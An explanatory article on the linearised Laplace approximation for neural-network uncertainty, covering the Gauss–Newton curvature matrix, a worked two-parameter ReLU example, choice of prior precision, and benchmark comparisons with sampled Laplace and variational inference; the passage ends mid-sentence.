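# The linearised Laplace approximation for neural networks: its cubic cost and its trouble with ReLU

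## Background: error bars for a trained network

The linearised Laplace approximation adds error bars to a neural network's predictions after ordinary training has finished, without changing the predictions themselves. It is a Bayesian method, so it uses a probability distribution over the network's parameters to express how far the data pin them down. The method places a Gaussian distribution around the trained parameters and calculates how much the network's output would vary across that Gaussian, treating the output as a linear function of small parameter changes. The method is limited because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of parameters, and because its error bars are erratic in networks built from ReLU units.

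### Networks and activation functions

A neural network is a function f(x, θ) that turns an input x, such as an image or a row of measurements, into C output numbers. The vector θ holds its P parameters, the weights and biases. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers, adds a bias to each, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to each result a. Without the activation function, all the layers together would amount to a single linear map.

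| Activation | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, a) | flat at zero for negative a, a straight line of slope 1 for positive a, a kink at a = 0 |
| tanh | (eᵃ − e⁻ᵃ) / (eᵃ + e⁻ᵃ) | a smooth S-curve that levels off at −1 and 1 |
| softplus | log(1 + eᵃ) | ReLU with its corner rounded off, always above zero |
| GELU | a·Φ(a), where Φ(a) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a | smooth, with a shallow dip to about −0.17 near a = −0.75 |
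| SiLU | a / (1 + e⁻ᵃ) | smooth, with a dip to about −0.28 near a = −1.28 |

Softplus, GELU and SiLU all approach ReLU when a is large and positive or large and negative. Near zero, their slopes change gradually, while the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. The slope of tanh approaches 0 in both directions. These slopes matter because linearised Laplace computes its error bars from derivatives of the network.

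### Why a trained network gives one answer

Training adjusts θ until the network's outputs fit N examples, each an input xₙ paired with a target yₙ. The result is a single parameter setting, θ*, and therefore a single output f(x, θ*) for any input. Suppose the examples record the strength of concrete samples aged between a week and three months. The trained network will also return a number for concrete aged ten years, with no indication that none of the examples were close to that age. Many other parameter settings, which ordinary training discards, would have fitted the samples about as well but given quite different numbers at ten years.

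Classification networks usually end in a softmax, a formula that converts the outputs into positive numbers summing to one. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* that reading these numbers as class probabilities has little statistical foundation. They cite Hein and colleagues (2019), who showed that a ReLU network's confidence in its answer becomes arbitrarily high as a training input is multiplied by larger and larger factors, even though this moves the input ever further from the training data.

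### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A Bayesian treatment keeps the discarded settings and gives each a weight. It starts from a prior, p(θ), a probability distribution that describes which parameter values are plausible before any data arrive. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability of the observed data D under a given setting. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over the parameters once the training data have been taken into account:

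p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The denominator p(D), known as the evidence or marginal likelihood, is the likelihood averaged over the prior. It does not depend on θ and only makes the total probability equal one, though it becomes useful for comparing one model with another. To predict the target y at a new input x, one averages over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The more the plausible settings' predictions for x differ, the wider the averaged prediction is. This width is the missing error bar, and it would be large for the ten-year-old concrete.

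Neither the evidence nor the predictive integral has a closed form for a neural network. Computing them numerically on a grid is infeasible even for small networks, since ten values per parameter would require 10²⁰ evaluations for a network of twenty parameters. All practical Bayesian methods for neural networks therefore approximate the posterior.

Ordinary training already does part of the work, because it searches for the posterior's highest point. To see this for a network with one output, assume that each target equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and that the prior on each parameter is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/α. The number α is the prior precision. Taking the negative logarithm of Bayes' rule gives

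−log p(θ | D) = (1/2σ²) Σₙ (yₙ − f(xₙ, θ))² + (α/2) Σᵢ θᵢ² + constant

The first term comes from the likelihood and the second from the prior. Multiplying through by 2σ² gives the sum of squared errors plus ασ² times the sum of squared parameters. This is the standard squared-error loss with weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero. If σ = 0.1 and α = 1, the penalty coefficient is 0.01. The parameters that minimise this loss have the highest posterior probability. They are called the posterior mode, or the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, and are usually written θ*. The same argument applies to classification, with cross-entropy loss in place of squared error.

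Training usually stops near a minimum, rarely exactly at one. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) uses the pretrained weights in place of the mode, which is common practice.

### Noise in the data and uncertainty about the parameters

Two samples of the same concrete mixture, cured for the same number of days, will break at slightly different loads, and testing more samples will not remove that scatter. The mixture's strength at ten years is uncertain because nobody has tested samples that old, and a few tests would remove much of that uncertainty. Noise in the observations is usually called aleatoric uncertainty, and ignorance about the parameters is called epistemic uncertainty (Arbel et al.).

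Denker and LeCun (1991) already drew this distinction in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*. They observed that a network's output can be uncertain even when its training data are noise-free, if there are too few examples to determine the weights. Better measurements would not remove this uncertainty.

For a network with Gaussian noise the two contributions add up:

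variance of a new observation at x = σ² + variance of f(x, θ) over the posterior

The second term is the predictive variance, which Laplace's method supplies. One could instead give the network an extra output and train it to predict the size of the noise. That can work well near the data, but far from them the predicted noise level is an extrapolation that no data constrain.

### Laplace's idea in one dimension

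Pierre-Simon de Laplace introduced the underlying technique in 1774 to approximate integrals. *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) lists a 1986 paper by Tierney and Kadane among the early works that used it for posterior distributions.

Picture the posterior of a single parameter as a hill. At the top the slope is zero, so the first thing that distinguishes one smooth hill from another, just around the summit, is how sharply it bends. Take the logarithm of the height and the region around the summit looks like an upside-down parabola. The exponential of an upside-down parabola is a Gaussian bell curve. One therefore finds the summit, measures the bend, and replaces the entire hill with the Gaussian that has the same summit and the same bend:

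log p(θ | D) ≈ log p(θ* | D) − ½ h (θ − θ*)²

Here h is the negative second derivative of the log posterior at θ*, which measures its curvature there. The matching Gaussian has mean θ* and variance 1/h, so a sharply curved peak gives a small variance, meaning that the parameter is well determined.

Suppose a coin has an unknown probability θ of landing heads, the prior on θ is uniform between 0 and 1, and ten tosses give seven heads. The posterior is then proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³, which peaks at θ* = 0.7. The negative log posterior has curvature 7/0.7² + 3/0.3² ≈ 47.6 there, so the Laplace approximation is a Gaussian with mean 0.7 and standard deviation √(1/47.6) ≈ 0.145. The exact posterior has mean 0.667 and standard deviation 0.131. The approximation is decent but visibly off because the true curve is lopsided. At θ = 0.5 the exact posterior has 44% of its peak height and at θ = 0.9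 only 22%, whereas the Gaussian has 39% at both. The Gaussian also puts about 2% of its probability on impossible values above θ = 1.

With 70 heads in 100 tosses, most of this discrepancy disappears. The curvature is ten times larger, and the Gaussian's standard deviation is 0.0458, compared with the exact value of 0.0453. More data make the posterior narrower, and the parabola fitted at the peak of the log posterior is more accurate over a narrower range.

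In a network with P parameters, the single number h becomes a P×P matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, and the variance 1/h becomes its inverse. In practice, the Gauss–Newton matrix, which needs only first derivatives, usually replaces the Hessian. The off-diagonal entries, which have no counterpart in the coin example, show how a change in one parameter can compensate for a change in another so that the network still fits the data.

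A Gaussian is harder to justify for a network than for a coin tossed a hundred times. A network may have far more parameters than training examples, and its posterior has many peaks. Some are harmless copies, because swapping two hidden units together with their weights leaves the function unchanged, so every peak recurs once for each possible reordering of the units. Other peaks correspond to different functions, and a Gaussian around one peak misses the rest. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* states that the Gaussian shape comes from cutting off a Taylor expansion after its quadratic term and is not evidence that the full posterior is Gaussian. The result is a local estimate around one trained solution.

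### Rivals and early history

Researchers often compare Laplace's method with three other approaches. Mean-field variational inference searches for the distribution closest to the posterior among those that treat all parameters as independent, which keeps the computation manageable but ignores every correlation. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples from the posterior by simulating a particle that rolls over the loss surface and receives random kicks. It is slow, and researchers often use it as a reference on small networks. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty, which requires training, storing and running every member. Much of the appeal of Laplace's method is that it needs only one trained network and doesn't change the training procedure.

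Its use for neural networks goes back to Denker and LeCun, who worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories on a network that read handwritten digits. They wanted the network to produce an error bar along with its best guess, so that later stages of the reading system could weigh one candidate character against another. They fitted a Gaussian around the trained weights, with one curvature hᵢ for each weight and no correlations between weights. For the variance of an output they gave the formula

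variance = Σᵢ γᵢ² / (β hᵢ)

in which γᵢ is the derivative of the output with respect to weight i, and β is a scale factor that expresses overall confidence in the training data. A weight adds a lot to the error bar if the output is sensitive to it and the data leave it loosely determined. The calculation took time proportional to that of running the network once. They did concede that β was harder to measure than they would have liked.

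MacKay's *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992) built a fuller theory on the same foundation. It covered error bars on both parameters and outputs, and it compared models using the evidence, which automatically penalises a model that is more flexible than the data justify. The evidence can also be used to set α without a separate validation set. In a technical report the same year, Radford Neal instead trained networks by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (then called hybrid Monte Carlo), and he developed the work further in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*.

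Neil Lawrence documented a weakness of Laplace's method in his 2001 doctoral thesis. If one draws parameters from the fitted Gaussian and runs the original network with them, the predictions can be very poor, because much of the Gaussian covers parameter values that fit the data badly. According to *Linearised neural networks*, a set of reading-group slides by Allingham, Antoran and Fortuin (2023), the state of Bayesian deep learning around 2019 was that ensembles worked for uncertainty estimation and everything else did not.

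The revival had already begun in 2018, when Ritter, Botev and Barber applied a compressed form of the curvature matrix to larger networks, although they still drew samples and had to counter the poor fits that Lawrence had described. A year later Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, returned to the linearised version and found that its error bars widened in the gap between two clusters of data, where those of mean-field variational inference stayed narrow. Khan and colleagues in 2019 and Immer and colleagues in 2021 then gave a justification for the linearisation. *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (2026) lists as later developments a 2022 paper by Antorán and colleagues on the mismatch between the method's assumptions and modern networks, and a 2025 method by Miani and colleagues that never builds the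 large matrix.

Foong and colleagues ran into both of the method's difficulties in their short paper. Inverting the matrix took time cubic in the number of parameters, which was tolerable only because their networks were small, with 50 hidden units per layer. They used only tanh units in their Laplace experiments because ReLU had caused problems with the linearisation.

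## Fitting the Gaussian around the trained weights

Once training has found θ*, fitting the Gaussian only requires computing and inverting the curvature matrix of the loss at that point. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) points out that this works even on a downloaded pre-trained network.

### From the loss to a covariance

Write L(θ) for the training loss, which equals the negative log posterior up to a constant:

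L(θ) = −Σₙ log p(yₙ | f(xₙ, θ)) + (α/2) Σᵢ θᵢ²

Its second-order Taylor expansion around θ* is

L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + gᵀ(θ − θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ A (θ − θ*)

where g is the gradient at θ* and A is the Hessian. At a minimum g is zero, so only the quadratic term remains. As in one dimension, this gives a Gaussian with mean θ*, now with covariance Σ = A⁻¹. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each parameter.

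The prior simply adds α to every diagonal entry of A, or αI in matrix form. The part of A that comes from the data is more difficult.

### Splitting the curvature

Take regression with one output. An example (x, y) adds (y − f)²/2σ² to the loss. Its derivative with respect to θᵢ is −((y − f)/σ²) ∂f/∂θᵢ. Differentiating again, with respect to θⱼ, gives two terms by the product rule:

(1/σ²) (∂f/∂θᵢ)(∂f/∂θⱼ) − ((y − f)/σ²) ∂²f/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ

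The first term is a product of first derivatives. The second term is the residual, the difference between the network's output and its target, multiplied by a second derivative of the network.

Other losses split in the same way. Let J(x) be the Jacobian, the C×P matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and let H_c(x) be the P×P matrix of second derivatives of output c. The curvature that example n contributes is then

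J(xₙ)ᵀ Λₙ J(xₙ) − Σ_c r_c H_c(xₙ)

Here r is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the outputs, and Λₙ is the negative of its second derivative. Both depend on the task:

| Task | Probability model | Residual r | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Gaussian noise of variance σ² | (y − f)/σ² | 1/σ² |
| Two classes | p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) | y − p | p(1 − p) |
| Several classes | p = softmax(f) | y − p | diag(p) − ppᵀ |

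*Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* (2020) explains that in classification, Λ is the variance of the label under the network's predicted probabilities. An example with p = 0.5 has Λ = 0.25, while one with p = 0.99 has Λ ≈ 0.01. Examples near the decision boundary therefore constrain the parameters far more than those the network classifies with confidence. In regression, Λ is the same for every example and is larger when the measurements are more precise.

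### The Gauss–Newton matrix

The term with the network's second derivatives causes most of the problems. Each example has P² of these derivatives for each output, and *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) calls them infeasible to compute in practice. They can also make the loss curve downwards in some directions, and inverting the Hessian would then produce negative variances. With ReLU, some of these derivatives do not exist everywhere.

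The standard remedy is to drop that term. What remains, summed over the training examples, is the Gauss–Newton matrix:

G = Σₙ J(xₙ)ᵀ Λₙ J(xₙ)

It needs only first derivatives, which backpropagation already computes during training. It also never curves downwards. For any direction v in parameter space,

vᵀGv = Σₙ (J(xₙ)v)ᵀ Λₙ (J(xₙ)v) ≥ 0

because Λₙ is either a variance or the inverse of one. G can still be zero along some directions, and with more parameters than NC it has to be, since each example constrains at most C directions. Adding αI makes the curvature strictly positive everywhere, so the inverse exists:

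Σ = (Σₙ J(xₙ)ᵀ Λₙ J(xₙ) + αI)⁻¹

Foong and colleagues print the regression version of this formula with a minus sign in front, which would make every variance negative. The minus sign is correct only when the formula is written with the Hessian of the log posterior, which is negative at a peak.

For regression and classification, Λ does not contain the target y. With α and σ² fixed, the targets therefore affect the covariance only through the trained weights.

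### Why dropping the term linearises the network

Under two conditions the dropped term would be exactly zero. The network could fit every target perfectly, so that all residuals vanish, but that would normally mean overfitting. Or the network could be linear in its parameters, so that its second derivatives vanish. Real networks meet neither condition, but one can impose the second by replacing the network with its first-order expansion:

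f_lin(x, θ) = f(x, θ*) + J(x)(θ − θ*)

This linearised network is linear in θ but still nonlinear in x, because J(x) is nonlinear in x. At θ* it has the same outputs and Jacobian as the original network, but its second derivatives in θ are zero. The Hessian of its loss at θ* is therefore exactly G + αI.

Immer and colleagues conclude that the Gauss–Newton step changes the model and should count as a separate approximation from Laplace's. The Gaussian describes the posterior of the linearised network, and does so exactly for regression with Gaussian noise, because the loss of a linear model is then quadratic. They argue that predictions should therefore come from the linearised network too.

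### A two-parameter example

Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, demonstrate their software on a network small enough to work through by hand. In their code it has one ReLU unit and two parameters:

f(x, θ) = θ₂ · max(0, θ₁x − 1)

The two training examples are x = 1 with target 1 and x = −1 with target −1, and α is 0.2. (The figure caption prints some signs differently, but the trained weights match the code.) With σ² = 1, the weights θ₁ = 1.656 and θ₂ = 1.042 are almost exactly at a minimum of the loss.

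At x = 1 the unit is on and the network outputs 0.683, which leaves a residual of 0.317. The Jacobian there is (θ₂, θ₁ − 1) = (1.042, 0.656). At x = −1 the unit is off. Small changes to the weights leave the output at zero, so the Jacobian is (0, 0) and this example adds nothing to G. With a semicolon between the rows, the matrix to invert is

G + αI = (1.286, 0.683; 0.683, 0.630)

and its inverse is

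Σ = (1.84, −1.99; −1.99, 3.75)

The standard deviations are 1.35 for θ₁ and 1.94 for θ₂, with a correlation of −0.76. The correlation is negative because raising one weight while lowering the other can leave the output at x = 1 nearly unchanged. Along the Jacobian, the variance is 0.58. At right angles to it, the data provide no constraint, so the variance stays at its prior value, 1/α = 5.

In this example, the network's only nonzero second derivative at x = 1 is the mixed one, ∂²f/∂θ₁∂θ₂ = 1, so restoring the dropped term changes only the off-diagonal entry of the matrix, from 0.683 to 0.366. The variances fall to 0.93 and 1.90, about half their Gauss–Newton values. The effect is this large because the residual is nearly a third of the target. It can also have the opposite sign. At θ = (2, 1.5) the network overshoots its target by 0.5, and the exact Hessian has an eigenvalue of −0.27 even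 with the prior included. Its inverse is therefore not a valid covariance matrix, though the inverse of the Gauss–Newton matrix still is.

### What the prior precision does

G has P perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue λᵢ of each is the curvature in that direction. The Gaussian's variance along eigenvector i is 1/(λᵢ + α) (*Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2025). The data determine this variance almost entirely when λᵢ is much larger than α, and the variance is about 1/α when λᵢ is close to zero.

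Increasing α narrows the error bars, but unevenly. In the example, raising α from 0.2 to 2 while keeping the weights fixed cuts the variance from 5 to 0.5 in the unconstrained direction, but only from 0.58 to 0.28 in the constrained one. In a large network with few examples, most directions are unconstrained, so α strongly affects the error bars, especially at inputs unlike the training data.

Tuning α again after training usually works better than keeping the value used as weight decay. *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* (2023) describes this tuning as crucial in practice, although it has no theoretical justification. The problem is that the Gaussian stays centred on θ*, which minimises the loss for the old α but not for the new one.

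### Choosing it by validation or by the marginal likelihood

The simplest way to choose α is to set some data aside, try a range of values, and keep the one that gives the held-out targets the highest probability. Some researchers add examples from outside the training distribution, so as to also favour values that give wide error bars on unfamiliar inputs (Daxberger et al.).

The alternative uses the marginal likelihood, which Laplace's method approximates by the volume under the fitted Gaussian. In the form that Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, use, its logarithm is

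log p(D | α) ≈ log p(D | θ*) − (α/2)‖θ*‖² + (P/2) log α − ½ log det(G + αI)

where ‖θ*‖² is the sum of the squared parameters. One picks the α that maximises this expression. The first term measures the fit to the data and does not change with α when θ* stays put. The second favours a small α, because a prior with high precision makes large weights improbable. The last two combine into −½ Σᵢ log(1 + λᵢ/α), which favours a large α. It compares the width of the prior with that of the posterior in each direction, and penalises a prior that spreads its probability over many settings that the data then rule out.

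In the two-parameter example, the terms that depend on α add up to −2.21 at α = 0.02, −1.45 at α = 0.23 and −4.11 at α = 2. The sum is largest at about α = 0.23, close to the 0.2 used in training.

Besides saving validation data, MacKay listed three advantages of the marginal likelihood. One can maximise it while the network trains, it is not noisy, and its gradient lets one tune many constants such as α at once. The gradient matters if each layer has its own α, since a grid search over ten values for each of ten layers would require 10¹⁰ trials.

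*Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (Immer, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to modern networks. Its algorithm trains normally for some epochs, then pauses at regular intervals to take a few gradient steps on the prior precisions and the noise level. It matched or beat cross-validation on a range of regression and classification benchmarks. For larger networks, the algorithm had to use an approximate curvature matrix, because computing the exact log-determinant takes as much computation as the inverse.

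The marginal likelihood is not always a better choice than optimising predictive likelihood directly. Weber and colleagues compared the two on a single toy problem, fitting a tanh network to noisy samples of a sine wave, and measured the negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better. With the full matrix and linearised predictions, choosing α from a grid by the marginal likelihood gave 0.85, and choosing it by the direct method gave 1.44. When gradient descent tuned σ² as well, the direct method did better, with 0.51 against 0.90 for the marginal likelihood.

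Arbel and colleagues report two criticisms of the formula. It measures the volume under one peak, while the true marginal likelihood includes every peak. The estimate is also sensitive to the prior variance, so comparing network architectures under an arbitrary fixed prior can mislead. Optimising the prior variance first makes the estimate a better guide to performance on new data.

### What the fit takes for granted

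The fit assumes that only one peak of the posterior matters, that the loss is smooth around that peak, and that training has reached it. Even the two-parameter network violates the first two assumptions.

The network's posterior has a second peak, exactly as high as the first, at (−1.656, −1.042), where the network fits the example at x = −1 but not the one at x = 1. A third peak, 94% as high, is at (0, 0), where the output is zero for both examples. The Gaussian covers only one of these three peaks properly.

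The loss also has a kink at θ₁ = 1, where the unit switches off for x = 1. This kink is half a standard deviation from θ*, so about 31% of the Gaussian's probability lies beyond it, where the quadratic does not describe the loss. Derivatives at θ* contain no information about the kink. The Gauss–Newton matrix avoids second derivatives that do not exist, but it does not smooth the loss around θ*. With more data, the Gaussian would narrow and less of it would cross the kink.

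The third assumption fails for almost every modern network, since people usually stop training when the error on validation data stops improving. The gradient g is then not zero, and the quadratic has its minimum at θ* − A⁻¹g instead of θ*. The calculation still runs, because G + αI is invertible at any parameter setting. Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, found that this causes errors mainly through the choice of α. The marginal likelihood contains ‖θ*‖², which can be badly wrong at the weights where training stopped. In one of their toy problems, the resulting error bars were wider than the spread of the targets.

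The remedy keeps the Jacobians and the curvature from the point where training stopped, but finds the minimum of the linearised network's loss. This problem is convex, so it has no misleading local minima and is much easier than training the network. The weights at that minimum replace θ* in the ‖θ*‖² term. Updating α and solving for the minimum are then repeated until α and the weights settle. The procedure changes the error bars but not the network's own predictions.

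Antorán and colleagues tested the correction on a version of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, that had no normalisation layers. Those layers would have raised a separate problem, because networks that use them have no minimum to reach. The correction lowered the test negative log-likelihood from 0.412 to 0.249 with a single α, and from 0.360 to 0.193 with a separate α for each layer. These runs used an approximate curvature matrix, but smaller networks with the exact matrix also improved.

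Training for longer did not solve the problem. Antorán and colleagues compared the corrected and uncorrected error bars at successive stages of training and found that the gap between them grew.

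## Predicting with the linearised network, and how well it works

We can convert the Gaussian over the parameters into an error bar on the output if we know how the output changes with the parameters. For the linearised network, the Jacobian describes this change, so the calculation is short.

### The formula for regression

At a given input x, the linearised network's output is f(x, θ*) + J(x)(θ − θ*). Under the fitted Gaussian, θ − θ* has mean zero and covariance Σ. A linear function of a Gaussian vector is itself Gaussian, so the output has mean f(x, θ*) and variance J(x)ΣJ(x)ᵀ. With the noise variance added, the prediction for a new target at x is a Gaussian with

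mean = f(x, θ*)

variance = σ² + J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ

The mean is the trained network's output, so adding error bars doesn't reduce accuracy. If Σ is diagonal, the second term of the variance reduces to the sum that Denker and LeCun used in 1991. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, lists the method among those that give a closed-form prediction in a single pass.

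In the two-parameter network of Weber and colleagues, the formula gives a predictive variance of 0.88 (standard deviation 0.94) at the training input x = 1. At x = 2, beyond the training data, the network outputs 2.41 and the Jacobian is (2.084, 2.312). The standard deviation is 2.97, about three times that at x = 1.

### Classification

In a classifier, the same calculation applies to the C logits, the outputs that enter the softmax. Their distribution is Gaussian, with mean f(x, θ*) and C×C covariance J(x)ΣJ(x)ᵀ. The predicted class probabilities are the average of the softmax over this Gaussian, and this average has no closed form.

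One can estimate the average softmax output by sampling logits. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for uncertainty methods on fine-tuned multimodal language models, factors the covariance into LLᵀ, draws a vector ξ of C independent standard normal numbers, and applies the softmax to f(x, θ*) + Lξ. Repeating this many times takes little compute because each draw involves only C numbers and the network does not have to run again. The benchmark's parameters are those of LoRA adapters, small matrices trained on top of a frozen model, so the Jacobian covers only the adapters.

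With two classes there is a good approximation without any sampling. If the single logit has mean f and variance v, the averaged probability is roughly

p ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−f / √(1 + πv/8)))

A logit of 3 with no variance gives a probability of 0.95. With a variance of 4, the probit approximation gives 0.87. *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* attributes this approximation to a 1990 paper by Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen. For more than two classes, it lists an extension by Gibbs and a method by Hobbhahn and colleagues that replaces the average with a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities.

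Averaging pulls a two-class probability towards one half but never past it, so the predicted class stays the same. With more classes, some logits can be more uncertain than others, and averaging can change which class has the highest probability. The classifier's accuracy can therefore change slightly, whereas the mean prediction in regression stays the same.

### Why the original network does worse

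Sampled Laplace draws parameters from the same Gaussian but runs the original network with them. Its predictions are usually much worse than the linearised network's, even though it makes one fewer approximation.

The two-parameter network shows this at the training point x = 1, where the target is 1 and the trained network outputs 0.68. Sampled Laplace averages the original network's output over the Gaussian, which gives a mean of −0.40 with a standard deviation of 2.6, so it no longer fits the point.

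Immer and colleagues explain the failure with a classifier that has the logit

f(x, θ) = 5·tanh(wx + b)

and two parameters, w and b. The training labels are 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x, so any sensible slope w is positive. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo confirmed that the true posterior has no mass at negative slopes and is lopsided in w. The Gaussian is symmetric about the mode, however, and wide enough to extend below w = 0. When a draw lands there, the original network gets the classes the wrong way round.

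Suppose the mode is at w = 2, b = 0 and a draw is at w = −1, b = 0. At x = 1 the trained network has a logit of 4.82. With the drawn parameters, the original network's logit is −3.81, so the correct class has a probability of 0.02. The linearised network instead adds to 4.82 the change in w, −3, times the derivative of the logit with respect to w. This derivative is only 0.35 because tanh has almost levelled off at this point, so the linearised logit is 3.76 and the correct class has a probability of 0.98. Nearer the step, at x = 0.25, the same draw changes the linearised prediction to a logit of −0.64. Some doubt is reasonable there because the data do not determine exactly where the step lies.

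Linearisation limits the harm done by draws from regions where the Gaussian has mass and the true posterior has none, but it doesn't improve the Gaussian. Immer and colleagues accordingly attribute the poor fit to predicting with the original network, not to the Gaussian.

Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, trace the problem to directions in parameter space that the data don't constrain. The Gaussian keeps its full prior variance in these directions. Moving along them doesn't change the linearised network's training predictions, but the original network's predictions stay the same only to first order, and a step on the scale of the prior's standard deviation is rarely small enough for that approximation to hold.

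In the two-parameter network, the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 2.24 along the free direction. Moving one standard deviation one way switches the unit off and changes the original network's output from 0.68 to 0. Moving the same distance in the opposite direction changes it from 0.68 to −1.57. The linearised network's output stays at 0.68 in both cases.

Roy and colleagues tested their explanation by adding training data while keeping the number of parameters fixed, which leaves fewer free directions. Sampled Laplace then fitted better. It can still fit poorly in networks without more parameters than data, although they write that this does not happen. Two distinct inputs are enough to constrain both parameters of the tanh classifier, yet some of its draws still swap the classes. A direction that the data constrain can cause trouble if the constraint is loose enough for the Gaussian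 to extend well beyond the true posterior.

### Results on classification

Immer and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a convolutional network and a compressed form of the curvature matrix. They also tested the earlier method of Ritter, Botev and Barber, which runs the original network but artificially narrows the Gaussian (damping).

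| Prediction | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error | Detection of unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain trained network | 80.9% | 0.605 | 0.066 | 0.792 |
| Sampled Laplace | 21.7% | 2.114 | 0.095 | 0.689 |
| Sampled Laplace with damping | 80.8% | 0.588 | 0.052 | 0.783 |
| Linearised Laplace | 81.4% | 0.601 | 0.084 | 0.843 |

Lower is better for the negative log-likelihood and for the calibration error, which measures how much predicted confidence differs from accuracy. The last column is the chance that a photograph of a house number, which belongs to none of the ten classes, gets a more uncertain prediction than a CIFAR-10 photograph.

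Sampled Laplace does little better than guessing, which would give an accuracy of 10% and a negative log-likelihood of 2.30. Linearising the network while keeping the same Gaussian restores the accuracy. Compared with the plain network, linearised Laplace is considerably better at flagging unfamiliar images, but its likelihood is almost the same and its calibration is slightly worse. Damping also greatly improves sampled Laplace, giving better likelihood and calibration than linearisation, but Immer and colleagues object that damping shrinks the Gaussian by an uncontrolled amount.

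The tests on eight small classification datasets used networks with two hidden layers of 50 tanh units, small enough to compute the full curvature matrix. Linearised Laplace had a better likelihood than sampled Laplace on all eight. Compared with the plain network, it was better on three and worse on five. The differences were mostly small, except on a dataset of handwritten digits, where its negative log-likelihood was 0.250 and the plain network's was 0.094. Fitting a new Gaussian to the linearised network by variational inference, instead of keeping the one centred on θ*, reduced the 0.250 to 0.150.

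### Error bars in a gap between data

In their first regression test, Foong and colleagues used two separate clusters of noisy samples from a sine wave. The network had one hidden layer of 50 tanh units, and they fixed the noise standard deviation at its true value, 0.1.

Foong and colleagues compared linearised Laplace with two versions of variational inference and with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The mean-field version gave error bars about as narrow in the gap in the data as at the data itself. The full-covariance version, which allows correlations, gave wider error bars in the gap, but its error bars near the data were slightly too wide. Linearised Laplace and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo both gave narrow error bars near the data and wide ones in the gap. Since Hamiltonian Monte Carlo used the same network and prior, the narrow error bars in the gap must come from the mean-field approximation.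 Foong and colleagues left sampled Laplace out of the plot because its error bars would have filled it.

They then used nine regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection that researchers often use as a benchmark. The standard test sets are random samples of the data, so most test points have training points close by. Foong and colleagues added "gap splits" to these standard splits, one for each input variable. To make each gap split, they sorted the examples by that variable, kept the middle third for testing and trained on the outer two thirds.

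The differences were greatest on the energy and naval datasets. The table gives average test log-likelihoods for networks with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units. Higher values are better, and a difference of 1 corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability density.

| Method | Energy, standard | Energy, gap | Naval, standard | Naval, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain trained network | −1.1 | −104.5 | 5.5 | −260.3 |
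| Mean-field variational inference | −0.8 | −100.2 | 5.8 | −385.3 |
| Full-covariance variational inference | −1.8 | −9.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Sampled Laplace | −2.8 | −14.1 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Linearised Laplace | −0.8 | −6.5 | 6.4 | −15.7 |

On the energy dataset, performance in the gap drops sharply for the plain network and mean-field inference, but fairly little for linearised Laplace. The averages are imprecise, with standard errors of 59 for mean-field inference and 2.8 for linearised Laplace. Full-covariance inference averages −9.2 with a standard error of 4.2, so it is not clearly worse than linearised Laplace.

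Foong and colleagues conclude that only linearised Laplace does well on the standard splits and avoids catastrophic results on the gap splits. On the naval dataset, though, its score drops by 22 from the standard splits to the gap splits, so the typical probability density it assigns to a test target falls by a factor of about four billion. That is mild compared with the plain network's result, but full-covariance inference and sampled Laplace hardly drop at all. Their scores on the standard naval splits are much lower than linearised Laplace's, as expected from error bars that are too wide everywhere. With two hidden layers, sampled Laplace loses its advantage in the gap, scoring −52.0 against linearised Laplace's −20.8. Foong and colleagues did not run full-covariance inference on the deeper networks because it took too long to train.

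The methods differ much less on the seven datasets other than energy and naval. On the gap splits of those seven, linearised Laplace and mean-field inference with ReLU units performed about equally well. On the standard splits, using networks with one hidden layer, linearised Laplace had a higher average score than sampled Laplace on all nine datasets. The difference was large on yacht, where linearised Laplace scored −1.0 and sampled Laplace −3.8.

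### Why the gap needs correlations

Mean-field inference fails in the gap because a network can change its output between two groups of data, while still fitting both, only by changing several parameters together. Foong and colleagues argue this with two ReLU units, but one is enough to see the point. Consider

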